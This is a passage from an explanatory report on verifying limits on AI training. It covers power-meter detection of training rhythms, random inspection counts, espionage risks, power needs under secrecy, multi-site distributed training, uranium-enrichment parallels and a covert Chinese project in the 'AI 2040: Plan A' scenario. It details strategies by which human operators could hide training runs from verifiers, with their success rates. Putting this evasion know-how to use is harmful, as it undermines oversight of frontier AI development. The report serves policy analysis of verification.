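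The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and overheating or a congested network can slow a run for hours. A test for one fixed frequency catches 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm typically drifts by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the strongest continuous path through the frames, subtracting a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training leaves a strong path, but inference doesn't because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

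This program caught every run at that level of drift, but only 33% of runs with one meter reading per second instead of two.

Its false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would still produce about three false alarms a day at every compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence from successive windows, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the suspected run. The table shows how the most effective hiding strategies fared.

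| Hiding strategy | Five-minute windows hidden | Cost to the operator | Runs caught within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pauses between steps | 24% | 159% more time | Not tested, but most windows reveal the run |
| A few very long steps among many ordinary ones | 55% | 267% more computing | All, within six hours |
| Widely varying steps with a normal average length | 73% | 93% more computing | 87% |

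Nearly all the runs that escaped for a day would have escaped this test indefinitely. The amount of extra computing is also uncertain for large models, because Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with only 30 million parameters.

All the detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of inference and have not checked it against real recordings. In Parshall's evidence from three real training jobs, the cycle repeated every 10 to 16 seconds rather than about once a second. The program as tested looks only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss these jobs. However, they ran on just 8 or 16 chips and may not represent a large training run. A verifier could also search for slower cycles by using longer frames.

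Parshall also added the jobs to recordings from real power lines and searched for the rhythm with a different program, which checks whether a fixed band of frequencies is stronger than usual for that line. Commercial lines have three live wires. When the operator connected a 16-chip site to only one of them, the program could detect the rhythm in almost every hour, but when the operator spread the load evenly over all three, the other loads on the line mostly masked it.

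Batteries between the meter and the chips could hide the rhythm entirely. The verifier could put a meter between the batteries and the chips, but that requires more access. A rhythm can also have a lawful cause. Kimpson and colleagues found that one chip's power controller produced a cycle about every two to three seconds, and some kinds of inference may also repeat regularly. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of a regular cycle but weaker evidence of training.

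Inspectors have to install the meter at a particular site, so they can use it to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. If the meter performed as well at real sites as it did in the simulation, a positive result would raise the probability in the example from 30% to more than 99%.

Koopmanschap and Barten draw the same distinction for vibration sensors. These could detect fans and compressors even underground, but only from close by.

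### How many random inspections it takes

Some covert sites will pass every test, particularly those behind a host factory's meter. Random inspections give the verifier a chance of finding these too.

Suppose k of N candidate sites are covert. One random visit misses them all with probability 1 − k/N, so n visits all miss with probability about e^(−nk/N). This falls to 5% when nk/N is about 3, so inspectors need about 3N/k visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one covert site. If 20 of 2,000 candidates were covert, they would need about 300 visits.

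The rule overstates the number of visits needed when there are only a few covert sites, because inspectors need not visit the same place twice. To have a 95% chance of finding a single covert site among 2,000, they would have to visit 1,900 of them, rather than the 6,000 the rule gives.

Parshall applied the exact version of this rule to the possible host sites in the United States. The table shows how many covert sites an operator would need to finish a run within two years and how many random inspections per year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in that time.

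| Size of run (FLOP) | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 sites, 24,112 inspections | 2 sites, 8,239 | 1 site, 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 sites, 2,649 inspections | 18 sites, 1,627 | 1 site, 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 sites, 267 inspections | 174 sites, 181 | 12 sites, 77 |

An operator who splits a run among smaller sites can choose from more hosts but also needs more of them, and that need makes larger runs easier to catch. The figures assume 8-bit training. With 16-bit arithmetic, an operator would need about twice as many sites, so inspectors would need roughly half as many visits to catch a run that uses many sites.

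Every figure in the table is lower than the roughly 30,000 inspections that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carries out each year. But the table assumes that inspectors know the size of the sites they are looking for. Parshall estimates that inspectors who do not know the size would need about 6,700 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 for one of 10²⁵.

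The table also assumes that every visit to the right place succeeds. An operator might move the chips before the inspectors arrive, or pass them off as ordinary servers. If only half of the visits to the right place succeeded, inspectors would need twice as many visits to find a run spread over many sites. For a run at a single 2,048-chip site, they would need 1,525 visits a year instead of 329, because they would have to go through the full list of candidates more than four times.

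The number of candidates may also be too low, because it leaves out hosts that draw less than five times as much power as the covert site. Parshall's simple screen missed enough of these hosts to double the number of inspections needed. With both corrections, catching a 10²⁶ run on 16-chip sites would take about 10,600 inspections a year, and catching a 10²⁵ run about 96,000. The OSHA comparison suggests that a large government could carry out enough inspections to search for the bigger run but not the smaller one. Even that may be optimistic, since inspectors would have to find a few cabinets of servers that the owner of a site such as a refinery is hiding, and OSHA's inspectors rarely have to do that kind of search.

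Random inspections are much less promising between rival states. At New START's rate of 18 on-site inspections a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding a covert site within two years only if at least about one candidate in 12 were covert. They could visit the three or so sites that both tests flagged in the example within a year, but visiting the 100 or so that the image test flagged would take more than five years. A foreign inspectorate would have to spend nearly all its visits on sites it already suspected from other evidence.

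A 95% chance of detection may not be enough to deter a violator. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, in which cheating pays if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of detection deters an operator only if they value the forbidden model at less than 19 times the penalty. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many inspections.

Detection can also come too late. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a run after its operator has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A 10-megawatt site can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 47 days, so an inspection programme designed to detect a run within two years could easily find it after the model was finished.

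### What monitoring reveals about the inspected state

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so verification required inspectors, but their visits would also create opportunities for spying. As Daley recounts, the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

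Monitoring electricity could also expose military and commercial secrets. The CIA used power supplies to study Soviet nuclear plants, and a rival with a full set of utility data could learn which military sites are busy and when their activity changes. Detailed readings from a data centre could show when a company starts a training run and how long it takes. The factories most able to host a covert site include refineries and semiconductor plants, which also have trade secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which ranks 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, lists loss of privacy among their drawbacks.

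Daley argues that this problem can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which makes the other side less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI may make this worse, because it can extract more secrets from the same readings, including readings a rival stored years earlier. Daley draws this argument mainly from the history of arms control, and no AI agreement has yet tested it.

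The objection is weakest when a government checks companies on its own territory, because it would not be giving a rival state a map of its grid. Utilities already hold the data, and Parshall notes that American law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes and allows administrative warrants. The government would still have to keep commercial information confidential.

States could share only the result of an agreed test with each other. A utility could screen its customers and pass on a list of suspicious sites without the underlying readings. The other side would then have to trust that the utility had included every customer, which is in doubt if the state is the suspected violator. The secure computing system that Harack and colleagues suggest might help to compare the data with outside estimates, but it could not correct false readings.

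Daley proposes limiting how long the verifier may keep data and letting the inspected state check what the verifier has collected and passed on. He concedes that nobody has shown that these safeguards would work against a hostile government, and they could not stop its intelligence agencies from combining the results with other information.

Site visits may be easier to limit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which areas inspectors may enter. The same approach could work for AI because inspectors looking for servers have little need to examine a refinery's chemical process. But a state could use these rules to keep inspectors out of the room where the servers are.

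Daley also recommends that states test monitoring methods together before they negotiate a treaty, to learn what each method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI equivalent would have to move much faster.

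## Whether secrecy forces a smaller or slower power supply

A government that breaks the agreement openly can use its declared data centres, which are already connected to power and running. In late 2026, the three largest American sites together had about 2,800 megawatts for computing equipment. A single site using 1,000 megawatts to run H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under five days. A covert operator has to avoid using most of that capacity or use it while inspectors are watching.

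### What open breakout can draw on

A government in open breakout could also link its sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a feasibility study of connecting 23 large data centres, which would draw 10 gigawatts in total, with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. At that power, even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take less than five days.

New capacity takes longer, but a government can give a project priority in every queue. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an American national project could bring forward the growth of training runs by about two years. Private plans are already on a similar scale. In 2025, Anthropic expected training the most advanced models to require 5-gigawatt data centres by 2028, though it was arguing for easier permits at the time.

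Few countries could do this. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that projects in the United States move faster than in most other countries, although grid capacity, permits and local opposition increasingly slow them. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States but leads it in power plants, transformers and electricity generation, as the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out. A Chinese breakout would therefore probably run short of chips before power.

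The table compares the two cases. The covert figures are rough judgements from the evidence on each source, not measured limits.

| Source of power | Open breakout | Covert run | What secrecy rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | About 1,000 MW at the largest sites, at once | The same power, but only under a false description of the work | Work that inspectors' meters or records would expose |
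| Grid connection | Hundreds of MW in 1–7 years, or sooner with government priority | 3–10 MW in an existing building within months; 100 MW in about 18–30 months | A large substation with no plausible customer |
| Factory | The whole connection, such as 482 MW at Hawesville, in 17 months or more | About a fifth of the host's load: 32 MW at a 160 MW plant, 160 MW at an 800 MW smelter | Closing the factory to free its power |
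| Small gas turbines | Over 500 MW in about six weeks, as at Southaven | About 10 MW at a site that resembles a mine or port | Dozens of turbines in the open |
| Large power stations | Existing stations at once; new turbines in 3–7 years | An existing station on the state's own grid | Little, because a new station takes too long anyway |

For a private company, secrecy probably reduces the usable supply from hundreds of megawatts to about ten. A state loses less, since it can draw 100 megawatts from its own grid and control the records. But it can't build that supply quickly without attracting attention. xAI installed its turbines in weeks because it was willing to let neighbours and photographers see them.

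### The longest run worth starting

An operator with a small power supply can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and training methods improve during a long run, so a shorter run that starts later may overtake it.

Researchers at Epoch AI worked out the limit in 2022. Suppose that better chips, better methods and bigger budgets together make each day of training more productive at a rate *g* per year. An operator who wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and starts *T* years before it, gets useful computing in proportion to T × e^(−gT). The first factor rewards an early start and the second penalises it. Their product is largest when:

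T = 1 ÷ g = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here computing per dollar grows at rate g_H, the efficiency of training methods at g_S, and spending at g_I. These are continuous rates, so growth of 50% a year is a rate of ln 1.5, or 0.41.

Rahman and Parshall both apply the formula to a world under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| | Under the agreement | At today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 6% more each year | 1.37 times as much each year |
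| Efficiency of training methods | 50% more each year | 3 times as much each year |
| Spending | 3% more each year | 3.5 times as much each year |
| Sum of continuous rates | 0.49 | 2.67 |
| Longest run worth starting | 740 days | About 4.5 months |

By slowing progress, the agreement also makes a run of up to two years worthwhile, and a two-year run needs less than a fifth of the power of a 4.5-month one. This table gives the smallest steady supply that would finish a run on H100s within each time limit, using the same 16-bit assumptions as before.

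| Size of run (FLOP) | Power to finish in 740 days | Power to finish in 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.06 MW | 0.34 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 0.6 MW | 3.4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 6.3 MW | 34 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 63 MW | 340 MW |

The result depends mainly on how fast training methods improve. Rahman took the 50% figure from correspondence with the agreement's drafters, and the agreement aims to stop that progress. If methods improved by only 20% a year, the limit would rise to about 3.7 years. If they kept improving threefold each year while the other two rates fell as planned, the limit would drop to about ten months, and a 10²⁶ run would need around 15 megawatts.

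The formula also assumes the operator keeps the same chips and methods throughout. An operator who can upgrade partway through has less reason to wait before starting, so a real project could last longer than any single run in the table.

### Splitting a run over many sites

A covert training run could also combine many small power supplies at separate sites. In conventional training, all the chips update one shared copy of the model at every step, which requires extremely fast connections. In distributed training, each site keeps its own copy, trains it for a number of steps, and then exchanges a compressed summary of the changes with the other sites. An ordinary internet connection can carry that traffic.

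Splitting a training run across sites reduces the load at each site but usually raises the total, because it wastes computing. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. A small site also has limited memory, so the operator may have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate these losses for unregistered sites of 16 H100-equivalents. With 100-megabit-per-second connections, two such sites could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within the two-year limit, using about $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and about $31 million, roughly three times the cost of a single-site run. Only 37% of the computing would be effective. Memory limits would further reduce the model's quality, to that of an efficient run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

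Estimates for larger runs differ widely. Rahman's cheapest arrangement for 10²⁶ FLOP has 4,706 sites and costs $3.8 billion. Parshall, who used a modified version of the same simulator and assumed connections ten times faster, estimates 131 sites if memory is unrestricted and 298 if it isn't. The faster connections probably explain much of the gap, because by Rahman's figures, waiting for the network would cut the work done by the chips at the 4,706 sites by more than 90%.

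At 26 kilowatts per site, Parshall's 298 sites would draw about 7.7 megawatts. The same run would draw 3.2 megawatts if splitting caused no losses. Rahman's 4,706 sites could draw up to 122 megawatts, although idle chips would use less. In Rahman's case, splitting would not reduce total power and would create thousands of places to search.

There is little evidence for either estimate at this scale. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than 10²⁶. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model. Larger sites avoid most of the uncertainty. Parshall estimates that a 10²⁷ FLOP run takes 12 sites of 2,048 chips, only two more than it would with no losses.

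Each extra site also involves more people. Parshall thinks that repairs at 130 small sites would occupy one or two technicians full-time, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice an unusual installation. One technician can look after sites that are close together, but these add the equivalent of nearly 3,000 homes to one part of the grid. Spreading them out makes the load harder to notice, but more people have to know about them.

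This risk grows quickly with the number of sites. If, for illustration, each site had a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, independently of the others, a single site would have a 2% chance of exposing it within two years, while the chance that at least one of 130 sites would do so is 93%. An operator might limit the damage by telling the staff at each site as little as possible, but chips found at one site could still lead investigators to the rest.

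Splitting also requires more chips than a single site, and Rahman considers chip tracking especially effective against it for that reason.

### What uranium enrichment suggests

Secret nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel, because enriching uranium once required an enormous power supply and later did not.

The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A modern centrifuge plant, which spins the gas, uses about 50. The diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, which the CIA sized from a photograph of a control room, drew about 900 megawatts. Modern centrifuges could do the same work with about 20 megawatts, and the CIA's method would not have worked on a load that small.

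Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium during the Second World War, is the best evidence that a large load can stay secret. Germany never learned what the plants were for, even though the site's demand reached around 300 megawatts in 1945 and its workforce peaked at about 80,000. The army chose the site partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, could supply the power.

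But Germany had no satellites and no aircraft that could photograph Tennessee and return. The Soviet Union did learn about the project through spies, one of whom worked at Oak Ridge. A modern verifier has satellites, so Oak Ridge is weak evidence that a 300-megawatt site could stay hidden now, though it is better evidence that a state can keep its own utility and newspapers quiet.

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. These would probably need no more than a few hundred kilowatts, so electricity use would have been a very poor clue to the plant's existence. Western intelligence services found it anyway, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching uranium.

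Fordow had a small power supply, but it still needed tunnels, specialised equipment and staff. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes an assessment that intelligence services would probably detect the construction of any significant undeclared nuclear facility. Any such assessment is limited because the record behind it can include only facilities that were found.

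Like enrichment, AI training is coming to need less power for the same result, though the change is more gradual. Epoch AI reports that computing per watt improves by 40% a year. At that rate, a fifty-fold saving like the one from diffusion to centrifuges would take about 12 years. Better training methods could have a similar effect sooner. If their efficiency triples each year, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls fifty-fold in under four years. At the 50% annual improvement assumed under the agreement, that would take nearly ten years.

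### The case for a larger, faster run

Secrecy may not favour a small power supply, because the operator needs to stay hidden only until the model is finished. A larger site is easier to notice, but it runs for less time.

Suppose the verifier has a constant chance of discovering a site, at a rate of *r* per year. The chance of discovering it within *t* years is then:

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−rt)

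A site ten times as large finishes a given run in a tenth of the time. If it is also ten times as likely to be discovered each day, the two effects cancel out. If it is only five times as likely, the larger site has a lower chance of being discovered before the run ends.

That comparison leaves out the time it takes to build the site, which the next table adds for a 10²⁶ run on H100s. **The construction times and discovery rates are invented** and serve only to show how the calculation works.

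| | 10 MW | 30 MW | 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (invented) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Training | 15 months | 5 months | 1.5 months |
| Chance of discovery at a rate of 0.2 a year for every site, training only | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| The same, including construction | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Discovery rate that rises with size (invented) | 0.1 a year | 0.2 a year | 0.5 a year |
| Chance of discovery at that rate, training only | 12% | 8% | 6% |
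| The same, including construction | 16% | 25% | 66% |

The largest site is the best choice at either set of rates if the operator doesn't have to build anything. Construction removes that advantage, and it makes the smallest site clearly the safest if large sites are also easier to notice.

If a state prepared a site before the agreement took effect, there would be little risk of construction revealing it, and a declared data centre would need no construction. The largest declared sites could finish the run within days, so a state willing to risk being caught might do better to misuse its declared power than to hide a new supply. Inspectors with meters on the site could notice the run, but perhaps too late to stop it.

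If verifiers respond slowly, a covert developer has more reason to train quickly. A verifier that needed three months to confirm a suspicion and act could not stop a 47-day run that it first noticed after training began, so it would have to discover the site during construction. If the run lasted 15 months, the verifier could discover it up to a year after training began and still stop it.

A constant discovery rate is unrealistic. The risk is probably highest when builders clear the land, when large equipment arrives and when the load first appears. The operator of a 100-megawatt site would also have to keep it secret for much longer than 47 days once experiments and later training are included.

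Whistleblower schemes and inspections give violators a reason to choose shorter runs, while the cost and visibility of extra hardware give them a reason to choose longer ones. Rahman considers both effects and expects some violators, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs, up to the limit set by the formula. Even in six months, the small sites in Rahman's simulations could exceed the limits by a wide margin.

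### The covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. In the scenario, China also runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later discovery. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten use the roughly one million chips now unaccounted for as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

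The power such a project needs depends greatly on which chips it has.

| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent, at the meter | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | 2.7 kW | 1,350 MW | 4,050 MW |
| H100 | 1.6 kW | 800 MW | 2,400 MW |
| Blackwell, liquid-cooled | 0.85 kW | 425 MW | 1,275 MW |
| Three years newer than Blackwell, if efficiency improves by 40% a year | 0.31 kW | 155 MW | 465 MW |

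With Blackwell chips, the project would need about 425 megawatts. It could then complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

A single site of that size would be one of the larger data centres in the world today. Its substation and cooling equipment would be visible in any satellite photograph of the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider even a site with a fifth as many chips difficult to conceal. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, where satellite detection becomes doubtful, China would have to divide the project among at least 43 sites, each with its own staff and equipment.

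The Chinese grid could easily supply 425 megawatts, which is about 0.04% of the country's average load. Bitcoin miners in China drew at least twice as much after the 2021 ban, although officials probably tolerated some of them. A foreign verifier without utility data would have little chance of noticing the load in national figures. Inspectors with trustworthy meter readings could find many of the sites if each had its own grid connection.

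Factories could also supply the power. If the project were divided equally among ten smelters that draw 800 megawatts each, it would add about 5% to each smelter's load. Neither a screen for large increases in electricity use nor satellite monitoring of the smelters' activity would be likely to detect that. But each smelter would need a new or converted building with cooling for more than 40 megawatts, and an analyst comparing old and new photographs might well notice the cooling equipment.

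Gas turbines would be the worst choice. Small turbines would burn about 98 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate 425 megawatts. Without exhaust treatment, they would emit around nine tonnes of nitrogen oxides a day, and if they stood together, satellites might detect the plume, as they did at Southaven.

Power alone would therefore not prevent the Chinese government from running this project, as long as it was willing to use many sites. Timing is a bigger difficulty. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, so with only a year of preparation, China would have to use existing buildings, start construction earlier, or leave some of the chips idle while it built in secret after the agreement took effect.

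The project would also have to stay hidden for a very long time. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) says the hidden computing would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. It would take this long because the covert project has about 1/200 as much computing as the world's legitimate AI research, and the agreement restricts the new methods it could copy. Alexander helped write the scenario, so this is a summary of its argument rather than an independent check.

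In the simple model of discovery, a project has at least an even chance of surviving ten years only if the discovery rate stays below about 0.07 a year. At a rate of 0.2, the chance of discovery in that time is 86%. According to the scenario, someone would very likely discover a project of this size, and lie detectors and better monitoring would settle the matter by 2040.

One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would go further and destroy the factories and machines that make AI chips. The critic puts the chance that espionage would then expose a covert project of about 100,000 chips at over 70%, but this is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. The critic also suggests that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half of the 500,000 chips failed every five years and China could not replace them, only 125,000 would be left after ten years,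 and the project would need a smaller power supply.

One of the scenario's writers replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the legitimate projects would have so much more computing power. The chips might bring a large advantage if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry. A verifier therefore has to worry about smaller hidden power supplies under a stricter agreement.
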